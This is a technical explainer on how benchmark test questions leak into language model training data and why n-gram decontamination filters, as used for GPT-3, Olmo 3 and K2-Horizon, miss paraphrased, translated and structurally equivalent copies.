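# Limits of n-gram decontamination: why deleting exact matches leaves benchmark knowledge in training data

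## How test questions get into training data, and why developers try to remove them

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. Each question, together with its answer or reference solution, is an item. Many of these questions are also on the public web, where developers collect most of their training text. Training data is contaminated when it contains benchmark items or equivalent content. Decontamination means finding and removing that content, which developers mostly do by looking for runs of words that a training document shares with a test item.

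### What a benchmark score estimates

When a model scores 80% on a set of arithmetic word problems, people take the score as an estimate that it would solve about four in five similar problems that were not in its training data. Teachers draw the same inference from exams. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, notes that educators write questions their students have not seen, just as machine-learning researchers keep training and test data apart. If the model trained on the test questions, it may be reproducing stored answers, and the score is no longer evidence of how it would do on new problems.

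The effect does not take much data. In one experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a small open model on 15,000 clean examples, and trained a second copy on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six entire benchmarks, 13,735 examples in all. The clean copy averaged 42.5% on the six benchmarks and the contaminated copy 53.3%. A third copy, which trained on 1.2 million clean examples, reached 61.2%. A few thousand leaked examples therefore gave more than half of the gain that came from eighty times as much clean data. (The gain was uneven. On one of the six, a set of competition mathematics problems, the score did not move at all.)

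Besides wanting to report results honestly, developers need accurate benchmark scores during training to choose among checkpoints, the saved intermediate versions of a model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) notes that inflated scores can mislead developers in this choice and leave them with a worse final model. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure, considers contamination likely even when developers act in good faith.

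### Stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, each with its own data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes these stages for six open models. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. The largest of the six trained on 15.1 trillion tokens at this stage. Mid-training continues this task on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, here about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more reasoning, code and long documents.

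Post-training follows and uses two main techniques. Fine-tuning trains the model on demonstrations, each a request paired with a good response. Reinforcement learning gives the model tasks to attempt, scores each attempt automatically, and adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. The data for reinforcement learning are therefore problems with a way to check the answer, which is almost the same form as benchmark items.

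These datasets differ greatly in size. For Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) lists 6 terabytes for the main pre-training mix, about 3 gigabytes for fine-tuning and under half a gigabyte for reinforcement learning. Even in the smallest of these sets, the researchers found word-for-word copies of about half of one benchmark's test items, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed. A developer who filters only the web crawl would not check the data that most resembles test questions.

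### The benchmarks that recur in this research

Eight benchmarks come up repeatedly in research on contamination.

| Benchmark | What an item consists of |
|---|---|
| MMLU | A multiple-choice question from one of dozens of academic and professional subjects |
| GSM8K | A grade-school mathematics word problem with a numerical answer |
| MATH | A problem from high-school mathematics competitions; MATH-500 is a subset of 500 |
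| HumanEval | A description of a short Python function, with unit tests that check the code |
| MBPP | An entry-level Python programming task with test cases |
| CodeForces | A competitive-programming problem, usually with a long statement |
| MuSR | A long story, such as a murder mystery, generated from a tree of logical facts, with a question about it |
| ZebraLogic | A logic-grid puzzle, in which clues fix who has which attribute |

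### Routes of entry

Some test questions enter training data through web pages that quote them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search index over 46 terabytes of internet text and searched it for test questions from 24 benchmarks. Some matches came from blog posts and papers that quote a question as an example, and others from online quizzes that had taken questions from a benchmark. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, traces a large part of MMLU's electrical engineering section to a single educational website, which publishes the questions with answers and explanations. Olmo 3's predecessor was trained on a widely used web corpus that includes this site.

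Benchmark questions often appear in training data with their answers. Among the items that Xu and colleagues found almost entirely present in that same corpus, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's format. In a raw crawl from January 2025, the share was 58%, and for another 30.2% the question appeared alone. It is hard to keep a new benchmark from circulating because, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), copies soon spread through code repositories, forums and derivative datasets.

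Test questions can enter training data through public datasets that include test splits. Benchmark authors usually publish their items as files, often divided into a training split that anyone can train on and a test split meant only for scoring. A crawler can pick up the test file from a repository, or someone compiling a question-and-answer collection can include both splits. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists these accidents alongside deliberate contamination, in which developers add test items to raise their leaderboard rank.

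*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports unusually direct evidence of test files in pre-training data. Researchers gave ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a Baidu model, a few solved examples and one HumanEval problem, then let it keep writing after it had answered. The model wrote out the next four test problems in order, with their reference solutions, including the original's misspelling "examble". The prompt contained none of these problems. Scattered blog posts are unlikely to teach a model the order of the problems, so the training data probably held a copy of the file itself. Across many such runs, the model reproduced 96% of HumanEval, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. Those percentages count only complete, near-verbatim reproductions, so a low figure does not show that a model's training data were clean.

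Benchmark writers take much of their material from sources that developers also collect for training data. HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a passage, draws on the how-to site WikiHow. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that 12.4% of HellaSwag items overlapped with web text, compared with 1.1% for WinoGrande, whose questions were written from scratch. Textbooks and contest archives are a worse problem because they also print solutions. *StudyBench* (2026) tests whether a model can learn olympiad-level problem solving from eleven textbooks. The researchers had to remove every test problem taken from those books from the training copies, along with its solution and any entry in the answer key.

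The effect of a shared source depends on what it contains. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, reports that manual inspection of overlaps in three benchmarks found the source passages in the training data, but not the questions and answers. The model could have learned background from these passages, but could not have memorized answers from them. The effect is less clear for HellaSwag. *Gaperon* reports that the stronger models scored up to 15 points higher on the WikiHow items than on the rest, but could not determine how much of the gap came from indirect leakage and how much from real skill with that kind of text.

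Developers now have language models write much of their training text; the six models in *K2-Horizon* drew on about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. A model that was trained on benchmark items can reproduce them in the text it writes. In *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a corpus of synthetic science and mathematics text, a scan of 159.6 million documents found 17 in which the generating model had repeated GSM8K and MMLU questions word for word.

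The scan looked for shared runs of tokens, so the count of seventeen is reassuring only about literal copies. A generator can also write something close to a benchmark item without copying it, and many pipelines ask for this by having a model rephrase existing text, translate it or turn it into questions and answers. If the original page quoted a test item, the output may contain the same problem in different words. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* lists paraphrases, translations and other derived samples among the forms of benchmark content that string matching misses. Synthetic text can also overlap with a benchmark when its source is an ordinary public catalogue. In *MiST* (2026), a project on cybersecurity models, most of the samples that the filter removed were synthetic texts built from public lists of software vulnerabilities and attack techniques, and the benchmarks cite the same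 identifiers. Some of those samples may have been real leaks, and others may only have mentioned the same vulnerability.

### Exact and semantic duplicates

An exact duplicate is training text that contains a benchmark item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate poses or solves the same problem in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. In one of their examples, an MBPP task asks for a function that turns a list containing other lists into a single flat list. The reference solution works through the list with a stack. A document in Olmo 3's training data describes the same task with different names and solves it by recursion, using a function that calls itself on each inner list. The two programs look quite different, but a model that has learned to solve the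 training example has learned enough to solve the MBPP task. Contamination by semantic duplicates is called soft contamination.

Researchers agree less on how broadly to define contamination. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) define it as any leaked information that signals the correct answer to at least one test example. This includes test items that have been paraphrased, had parts removed or had context added. It also includes a training problem that is more general than the test item if the same method solves both, though someone with a narrower definition might call that ordinary study. The definition excludes general practice at a type of task. It usually also excludes test questions that appear without their answers, which Xu and colleagues do count.

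*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also distinguishes between test items entering the training data and "benchmaxxing", in which a developer trains on newly written problems that resemble the benchmark. Semantic duplicates are hard to classify this way, because a paraphrase of a test item can turn out to be the same problem as one written by someone who never saw the test.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a decontamination filter works. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are contaminated, and recall is the share of contaminated texts that the filter flags. For example, a corpus of one million documents might contain 100 contaminated ones. If a cautious filter flags 50 documents and 40 of them are contaminated, its precision is 40/50, or 80%, and its recall is 40/100, or 40%.

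Suppose a looser filter catches 90 of the 100 contaminated documents but wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand. There are 999,900 clean documents, so it wrongly flags about 1,000 of them. Recall rises to 90%, but precision falls to 90/1,090, or about 8%. Because contamination is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can outnumber the real cases. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) searched for shared runs as short as six tokens, where earlier work had used thirteen, and accepted more false alarms in return for better recall.

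Precision is easier to measure than recall, because someone can read a sample of what the filter flagged. Recall depends on the contaminated documents the filter missed, and nobody has a list of those. Developers can plant known cases to estimate it. NVIDIA's team, for example, tested its pipeline on more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks.

### Removing the text and removing the knowledge

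A report that a corpus "has been decontaminated" can mean either that the developer removed the text that matched the benchmark or that the corpus also no longer contains the knowledge in that text (the answer or the method of solution).

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch and collected 50-token passages from its training data that it could finish word for word when given the first half. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those passages and trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages. Near-copies and shorter fragments had survived the deletion, and some passages, such as counting sequences, were predictable. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

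That drop shows that stricter string matching reduces recitation, but a model can answer a question without reciting it. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data can still point to the right answer after the original questions are gone. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), on synthetic textbooks, states that its check covers only verbatim overlap and does not rule out paraphrased leakage. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its filter has the same limit for paraphrased and translated items. The K2 team logged every line it removed, so anyone can verify that the matching text is gone. Checking whether the knowledge is gone too requires searching the remaining text for reworded versions of the same problems, or testing what a model trained on it can do.

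## How n-gram filters work and which settings developers use

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, so a 13-gram is a run of thirteen. Developers search for n-grams that appear in both the training data and a benchmark, but their filter settings vary, so a test question that one developer deletes may pass another's filter.

### Building the index

A web page may print a test question with different capitals, punctuation or line breaks, so the first step is to normalize the text. For GPT-3, OpenAI put everything in lower case, removed the punctuation and split the text at spaces. The pipeline in *MixtureVitae* (2025), a report on an openly released training corpus, also converts variant forms of the same character to one standard form and deletes very common English words so that the n-grams consist of words with more content. Chinese has no spaces between words, so *Beyond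 Rephrasing* counts each Chinese character as half a word.

The program then cuts the item into overlapping n-grams. An item of L words has L − n + 1 of them. The baker question has 22 words, so it has ten 13-grams: words 1 to 13, words 2 to 14, and so on up to words 10 to 22. A hash function turns each n-gram into a number, and identical n-grams always get the same number. The program stores these numbers in an index that records which items each n-gram came from.

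Some developers prune the index before filtering. *MixtureVitae* removes exam instructions and other boilerplate, then every 13-gram that also occurs in the benchmark's training split. This removes wording that many items share, but it also removes any test question that accidentally appears in both splits, so the filter can no longer find copies of that question.

Next, the program cuts each training document into n-grams in the same way and looks them up. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the computation for n-gram matching as the size of the training set times the size of the test set, which is the amount needed to compare every pair of texts. With a hashed index, a lookup takes about the same time however many items the index holds, so the running time depends mainly on the amount of training text.

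The Allen Institute for AI saved further time with decon, the tool it wrote for its Olmo 3 models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the tool looks up n-grams only at regular intervals. When one matches, it searches in both directions and counts the neighbouring n-grams that also match. This sampling can miss a short copied run if no sampled n-gram lies entirely within it. If the samples sit end to end, a run must be almost twice as long as the n-gram to be certain of containing one.

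### Scoring a match

Let G(t) be the set of n-grams in test item t, and G(d) the set of n-grams in training document d. The strictest rule flags a document on any match at all:

|G(t) ∩ G(d)| ≥ 1

*Beyond Rephrasing* applied this rule, with 13-grams, to 686,000 synthetic textbooks and removed 579 of them. A typical book was about 44,000 tokens long, yet one matching run of thirteen words was enough to delete it. The paper therefore describes its counts as upper bounds on real leakage. Even with this strict rule, the deleted books held only about 0.07% of the corpus's tokens.

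A more lenient rule measures how much of the item the document contains. This measure is containment:

containment(t, d) = |G(t) ∩ G(d)| / |G(t)|

If a page quotes the baker question in full, containment is 10/10, or 1. If the page quotes only the first 15 words, it contains three of the ten 13-grams, and containment is 0.3. The developer picks a threshold between 0 and 1. Because some n-grams are stock phrases, a developer can also give each n-gram g a weight w(g), with rarer n-grams weighted more heavily. Containment is then the total weight of the shared n-grams divided by the total weight of the item's n-grams, so a match on "how many rolls does she sell in a" counts for more than a match on "which of the following statements is true about".

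### Jaccard similarity and MinHash

Jaccard similarity divides the shared n-grams by all the n-grams that occur in either text:

J(t, d) = |G(t) ∩ G(d)| / |G(t) ∪ G(d)|

Jaccard similarity suits texts of similar length, such as two copies of the same news article. It works badly for a short question inside a long page. A page of 500 words has up to 488 13-grams, and the baker question has 10. If the page quotes the question in full, containment is 1, but Jaccard similarity is 10/488, or about 0.02. A common threshold for finding duplicate documents is 0.8, which would miss this copy.

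Jaccard similarity is nonetheless popular because MinHash, a sampling method, can estimate it without comparing the full sets. A hash function gives every n-gram a number that is effectively random. For each text, the program keeps only the smallest number. Each n-gram in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two texts have the same minimum exactly when that n-gram occurs in both. So:

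P(min h(t) = min h(d)) = J(t, d)

The program repeats this with k different hash functions and estimates J as the share of functions on which the two minima agree. The standard error is √(J(1 − J)/k). For a true similarity of 0.8, that is about 0.13 with 10 functions and 0.04 with 100. Each document is reduced to a list of k numbers, regardless of its length. Locality-sensitive hashing then groups documents whose lists partly agree, so the program can skip most pairwise comparisons.

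OpenAI used MinHash with 10 hash functions to remove near-duplicate documents from GPT-3's training corpus, which shrank it by about 10% on average. This was deduplication, which compares training documents with each other, while decontamination compares them with test items. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine model releases and found none that reported using MinHash for decontamination.

Some deduplication pipelines use containment instead. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that drops a paragraph if more than 80% of its n-grams have already appeared. The pipeline records n-grams in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits in which each n-gram switches on a few positions. The filter uses little memory and never misses an n-gram it has recorded, but it can wrongly match a new one if other n-grams have switched on the same bits. When the researchers used too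 small a filter, 91% of its bits were switched on, and the pipeline deleted about 8 GB of text that a larger filter kept. OpenAI used Bloom filters to estimate contamination for GPT-2, then switched to exact matching for GPT-3.

### Settings for GPT-3 and GPT-4

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes the rule that later developers have copied most. OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for 13-grams from all its test and development sets. At first it deleted every document with a match, but this penalized long documents such as books. The filter would remove a whole book if a Wikipedia article used in a test set quoted one line of it. In the final version, OpenAI cut out each matching 13-gram and a 200-character window around it, which split the document into pieces. It discarded pieces shorter than 200 characters, and it deleted the whole document if it had split into more than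 ten pieces.

OpenAI also ignored any 13-gram that matched more than ten training documents, because most of these turned out to be well-known phrases or legal boilerplate. This exemption has a drawback. If more than ten pages quote a test question, its wording counts as common, and the filter leaves every copy in place. (The filter also had a bug that made it fail on long documents. OpenAI discovered this after training, could not afford to train the model again, and left several affected benchmarks out of its results.)

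Some publicly available software still uses the same settings by default. NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination*, a documentation page for its data-preparation tools, lists a default maximum n-gram length of 13 and a default maximum of 10 matches. Like GPT-3's filter, the tool skips n-grams that exceed the match limit and removes a window of text around the others, but NVIDIA lets the user set the window's width.

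Yang and colleagues report that OpenAI counted a shared string of 50 characters as contamination for GPT-4. Fifty characters is eight or nine English words, so this rule flags shorter overlaps than the 13-gram rule.

### What later releases disclose

Spiesberger and colleagues tabulated the decontamination procedures in releases from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). Every method that these releases name compares text with text. The n-gram lengths range from 10 for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5, which also used exact and substring matching. Two Qwen models used 13. Google mentions a semantic method in its Gemini 2.5 report but does not describe it. The researchers also found that newer releases either do not mention decontamination or refer readers to an older report.

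Developers who publish their data or training recipes give much more detail. The Olmo 3 team filtered its mid-training data and the long documents it added afterwards, but not the main pre-training mix, reasoning that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. It removed matches with every split of every benchmark in its evaluation suite, because for some benchmarks it also computed scores on the training questions. Sources differ on the n-gram length. Spiesberger and colleagues list 13 for Olmo 3, while *K2-Horizon* gives 5 tokens as decon's default for questions.

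The first version of the Olmo filter missed copies of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, because of a processing error. It also mishandled DROP, whose items are short questions about a long passage. The team then changed the tool to score the question, answer and passage separately. The question now counts most toward the result, and matches in the answer or passage serve as supporting evidence when the question is short or slightly edited. For multiple-choice tests, the tool compares the full text of the answer instead of its letter. With these changes, the filter found complete validation and test splits in the training data. Much of the leaked material came from existing collections such as Flan, whose compilers had inserted benchmark questions into templates.

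The K2-Horizon team used decon with a few changes, including raising the n-gram length for questions from 5 tokens to 8. Rare n-grams add more to the score, and a short item needs a closer match than a long one. The team deletes the whole document if the score is 0.85 or higher. It reports 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, counting each pair of a document and a benchmark item as one match. Two more datasets, which the team had not finished cleaning when it compiled these figures, add 12,616 matches.

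About 85% of the matches involve MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. GSM8K has 5,218 matches in only 966 documents, more than five per document, which suggests that many of these documents were lists of test questions. The team found no matches for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, or for the 2025 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

The K2-Horizon team scanned its training data against 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports scores. Text that matched only the other benchmarks is still in the training data, so anyone who tests a K2-Horizon model on one of them cannot rely on this filter.

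*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a lighter method that Amazon used on nine million fine-tuning examples. The program takes about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each benchmark item and deletes any training example that contains at least half of any one item's phrases. This is containment with a threshold of 0.5, estimated from a sample. Across ten benchmarks, the team removed 3,529 examples, of which 3,321 came from a single synthetic dataset and matched Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Six of the ten benchmarks had no matches.

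| Model or corpus | Unit of matching | Rule for flagging | What the developer deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 13 words | Any match, unless more than ten documents contain the run | The match and a 200-character window |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Sampled n-grams; sources give 5 or 13 tokens | Score above a hand-tuned threshold | The document |
| *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) | 13 words | Any match | The book |
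| Rufus-Air (2026) | About 20 sampled 8-word phrases per item | At least half of an item's phrases | The training example |
| K2-Horizon (2026) | 8 tokens for questions | Weighted score of 0.85 or more | The document |

These removal counts depend on the matching rule, the list of benchmarks and the size of the data, so they do not show which corpus was cleaner before filtering. K2-Horizon's count would be much smaller without MMLU, and *Beyond Rephrasing* would have removed fewer books if it had required half of an item to match.

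### The choice of n

Short n-grams match too much unrelated text. *Latxa* (2024), a report on a language model for Basque, explains that runs of one to five words are often frequent word combinations. It measures overlap for each benchmark at several n-gram lengths, taken from the quartiles of item length. For most benchmarks, the share of items with a match fell to almost zero beyond the first quartile. When OpenAI measured overlap in GPT-3's ordinary language benchmarks, it used runs of at least 8 words, because shorter ones gave too many accidental matches, and at most 13, to limit computation.

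Filters that use long n-grams miss copies with small edits. Changing one word alters every n-gram that contains it, up to n of them. Suppose a web page repeats the baker question but writes "buns" for "rolls" in both places. Each of the ten 13-grams contains at least one of the changed words, so a 13-gram filter finds no match. Three of the fifteen 8-grams are unchanged, so a rule that flags any 8-gram match would catch the page, but a rule that requires half of the item's 8-grams to match would not.

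Item length also matters, because a text shorter than n words has no n-grams. One MBPP task is only ten words long: "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere." A 13-gram filter built from task descriptions alone cannot find even a perfect copy of it. Adding the reference solution to the item helps only with documents that also copy the code. Some developers therefore adjust n to the benchmark. In its overlap analysis, OpenAI set n near the length of each benchmark's shortest items, with a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 13.

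The threshold can offset some of these problems. A short n-gram with a high threshold, roughly the combination in K2-Horizon and Rufus-Air, catches copies with scattered edits without flagging documents that share only stray phrases with a benchmark. But it may miss a document that contains only the decisive part of a long item, such as the final question and its answer, because the overlap is too small to reach the threshold.

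### False positives

Yang and colleagues give an example from MMLU in which two group theory questions each present two statements and ask which are true. One question covers groups whose order is the square of a prime and a general theorem about subgroups, and the other covers groups of order 42. Knowing the answer to one does not give the answer to the other, but both list the same four options in the same order: "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True".

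Whether a filter wrongly matches these two questions depends on its settings. If the option letters count as words, the shared block is twelve words long, so it contains five 8-grams but no 13-gram. If the filter keeps spaces and punctuation, the block is 59 characters long, and a 50-character rule flags it. If the filter strips them, only 40 characters remain, and the rule doesn't flag it.

Computer code contains similar boilerplate. When Chang and colleagues checked their data against SWE-bench, a test of whether models can fix real software bugs, the filter flagged 11,874 training examples. All of them matched one benchmark task that contained generic code for pytest, a common tool for running Python tests. The team looked into the high number, judged the overlap harmless and kept the examples. Deleting them automatically would have discarded more than three times as many examples as the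 team removed across all ten benchmarks.

Reading-comprehension tests produce another sort of false positive, because they supply passages that are often already on the web. BoolQ, for example, gives the model a Wikipedia passage and asks a yes-or-no question about it. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, searched samples of four web corpora for 13-grams from twelve benchmarks. As many as 11.25% of BoolQ items had a match in a single corpus, while nine of the twelve benchmarks stayed below 0.3% in all four. But a copy of the passage does not include the yes-or-no answer, and the model receives the passage during the test anyway. OpenAI also found passage-only overlaps for GPT-3. DROP was an extreme case, with 94% of its items marked as contaminated.

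Developers still cannot ignore benchmarks such as DROP, which pair questions with passages. The Olmo 3 team removed more than 60,000 DROP training examples from sources such as Flan, and these included the questions as well as the passages. A filter that scores the whole item as one text may give a harmless encyclopedia article a higher score than a real leak that contains only the question. Scoring the question and passage separately reduces this risk.

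### Why developers still use n-gram filters

N-gram filtering takes little compute because no neural network has to process the text. In one 37-minute test run, Gowtham and colleagues hashed the n-grams of a web corpus, removed the duplicates and kept 944 GB of text. Decontamination needs a smaller index because it only has to cover the benchmarks.

N-gram filters are also deterministic, so the same data and settings always lead to the same deletions. For each deletion, the developer can point to the words that caused it. *Beyond Rephrasing* stores the matched n-grams and the benchmark's name with every flagged record. The Olmo team published the configuration files for its earlier and final filters, so outsiders can rerun either. When a filter makes a mistake, a person can usually see why by reading the match, as Chang and colleagues did with the pytest code.

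False positives do little harm when matches are rare. In K2-Horizon's worst-affected dataset, the filter flagged 0.026% of documents, so deleting them would hardly affect training even if most were clean. Developers can therefore accept low precision for better recall, at least in large corpora. Wrong deletions matter more in a small, expensive set of fine-tuning examples, where reading the matches by hand is also more practical.

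N-gram filters find and remove many literal copies. About 172,000 of K2-Horizon's 197,149 matches scored 0.95 or higher, which means they were nearly exact.

N-gram filters can miss even unreworded copies when formatting varies, as it does in mathematics, where the same formula can appear in several notations. Chang and colleagues checked every 8-word phrase, instead of a sample, in competition problems and a set of science questions and found 26 contaminated pairs. A search by meaning, followed by manual review, found another 42. Most of the 68 pairs involved verbatim or lightly reformatted problems from the 2024 AIME, so the n-gram search had missed some unreworded copies.

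## Why a reworded question passes the filter

An n-gram filter compares strings of words, but two texts can pose the same problem with hardly any strings in common. Changing a few words can remove every match. Much of the equivalent content in training data differs from the test item by far more than a few words, and some of it isn't a rewording at all.

### The question about Janet's ducks

In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks "lay 16 eggs per day". She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model has to work out her daily income. She sells 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, so she earns $18.

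Yang and colleagues had a language model reword this problem. In the new version the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day", Janet "consumes three of them for her morning meal", and the last sentence asks for "the daily amount in dollars that she earns". The numbers and the answer are the same.

The original question has 52 words and the paraphrase has 54. The longest phrases they share are "muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market", at four words each. None of the original's 13-grams (40 in total) or 8-grams (45) appears in the paraphrase, so a filter that matches either length can't flag it, however low the threshold. GPT-4's 50-character rule also misses it, because the longest string the two versions share is about 25 characters.

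Yang and colleagues rejected paraphrases that an overlap check still caught, so this example is not a random rewording. That selection largely explains why 10-gram matching found none of their paraphrases when they later compared detection methods. Some questions were harder to reword than this one because long numbers, chemical formulas and technical names tended to remain in the reworded version and trigger matches.

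### How few changes are enough

Take a text of L words and change word number n, word number 2n, word number 3n and so on. Between any two changed words there are n − 1 unchanged ones, which is one too few for an n-gram. Fewer than n words remain after the last change. The number of changes needed to remove every n-gram is therefore

⌊L/n⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Fewer changes cannot work, because the text contains ⌊L/n⌋ separate blocks of n words, and each block needs at least one change.

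| n | Different n-grams in the original | Fewest changes that remove them all | n-grams shared with the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 45 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 48 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 48 | 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 48 | 17 | 5 |

The changes can be trivial. Janet's problem uses the word "every" three times. Replacing each "every" with "each" and "for $2" with "at $2" leaves no unchanged run longer than twelve words, so a 13-gram filter finds no match. A strict 8-gram rule would still catch this version, since 15 of the 45 8-grams are unchanged.

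Rules that require a certain share of the item's n-grams to match fail after even fewer changes. Two changes can leave only 14 of the 40 13-grams matching, which is below a threshold of one half.

Randomly placed edits are much less effective. If someone changes four of the 52 words at random, an average of about 12 of the 40 13-grams remain, and all of them disappear in fewer than 1% of cases. The chance of removing every 13-gram doesn't exceed one half until ten words are changed at random. A strict filter will therefore usually catch a page that quotes the question with a typo or two, but a paraphrase gets through because it changes something in almost every phrase.

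When a text has fewer than n words, ⌊L/n⌋ is zero, and even an exact copy passes. One MATH test item reads "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" It has nine words and so no 13-grams. It has two 8-grams, and changing any word except the first or last removes both. The benchmark's own training set, which developers are free to use, contains nearly the same question, "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" The longest run of words they share is "How many", and both have the answer 81.

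### Kinds of content that pass

A paraphrase gives the model the complete problem, often with its answer. Developers now produce paraphrases in bulk. About three quarters of the tokens *K2-Horizon* keeps from two NVIDIA collections of web text are synthetic: rephrasings, translations into English, and question-answer pairs generated from web pages.

A rewrite can go much further than swapping synonyms. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model write new stories from the trees of facts behind MuSR's murder mysteries. Each story changes completely, but the same reasoning still identifies the same culprit.

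Translating a question removes almost every string it shares with the original. In Olmo 3's training data, Spiesberger and colleagues found a short piece of Python with a Chinese comment describing the task of sorting a dictionary by value. MBPP includes the same task in English, though its solution sorts in descending order and the Chinese example sorts in ascending order. A model that can read both languages can learn the method from either version.

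A filter that misses a translated test question can still catch its English source. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of about 155 million English web documents translated into as many as 36 languages. The team released it without decontamination because they judged the risk to be low. A developer who searches the translations for English test questions will find almost nothing, but each translation keeps a link to its source document, so the developer could filter the English sources and delete every translation of a flagged page. This would remove translations of exact copies in all 36 languages, but not translations of questions that someone had already reworded in English.

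Bilingual training data need a separate check in each language. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a training set that keeps the English originals of its translated questions, so the researchers also checked the English half against their English tests for 13-gram matches.

In a coding problem, the solution can vary as well as the wording. One HumanEval item asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, and its reference solution is one line that calls Python's built-in sum function. Yang and colleagues found the same task in CodeAlpaca, a synthetic fine-tuning dataset, with different wording, a different function name, and a loop that adds the numbers one at a time.

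Training data can also contain a solution to a benchmark task in another programming language. One MBPP task is to find the volume of a sphere, and Olmo 3's pre-training data contains a short C++ function for this with no task description. A filter built from the English task has no description to match. The function gives the wrong volume because C++ rounds 4/3 down to 1 when both numbers are integers, but a model could still learn the formula from it.

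When a training item differs from a test item only in its numbers and names, the model gets the method but not the answer. In one GSM8K test item, Emil is 19, and at 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The task is to find the sum of their current ages, not counting Emil's. Yang and colleagues found a GSM8K training item with the same structure, in which Diane is 16 and the condition holds when she turns 30. If c is the person's current age and a the later one, the answer to both is a/2 + 2c, which gives 50 for Emil's family and 47 for Diane's. Researchers disagree about whether to count such pairs as contamination.

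Logic puzzles allow the same kind of substitution with words instead of numbers. Spiesberger and colleagues made variants of ZebraLogic puzzles by replacing whole categories, such as colours with shapes, so that "red" might become "square". The clues keep their logical form, and making the same replacements in the original solution gives the solution to the variant. Since the clues are mostly about these values, the replacements interrupt the matching text every few words.

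A training problem can also be more general than the test item. One MBPP task is to check whether two lists have an element in common. A training problem in Olmo 3's data is to list all the common elements, and the answer to the MBPP task is yes whenever the list of common elements is not empty.

Another MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the task becomes finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Olmo 3's training data include this standard exercise with a worked solution. The two problem statements share almost no wording, and a reader who doesn't know the trick might not see the connection.

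CodeForces publishes some problems in an easy and a hard version. One such problem asks how many triangular pieces someone can cut from a polygon-shaped cake using a given set of corners. The hard version allows y extra corners, and the easy version sets y to zero. Researchers found a reworded copy of the hard version in the training data, while the easy version was in the test set.

Some documents contain the fact or solution that answers a benchmark question but not the question itself. For example, one MMLU question is about which meat is on a traditional Reuben sandwich. Yang and colleagues matched this question to a Flan training example made up of a short encyclopedic passage and a similar question. The passage says that the sandwich contains corned beef, so the passage alone would be enough to answer the MMLU question. However, few people would call an encyclopedia article about sandwiches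 a leak, and a filter that removed every such article would remove the knowledge that MMLU is supposed to test.

Palavalli and colleagues count an answer without its question as contamination mainly when the model has to write text, as in summarization, because a bare label such as 0 or 1 reveals nothing without the question. They also count alternative correct answers, such as a different summary of the same book, which may not share a phrase with the reference summary.

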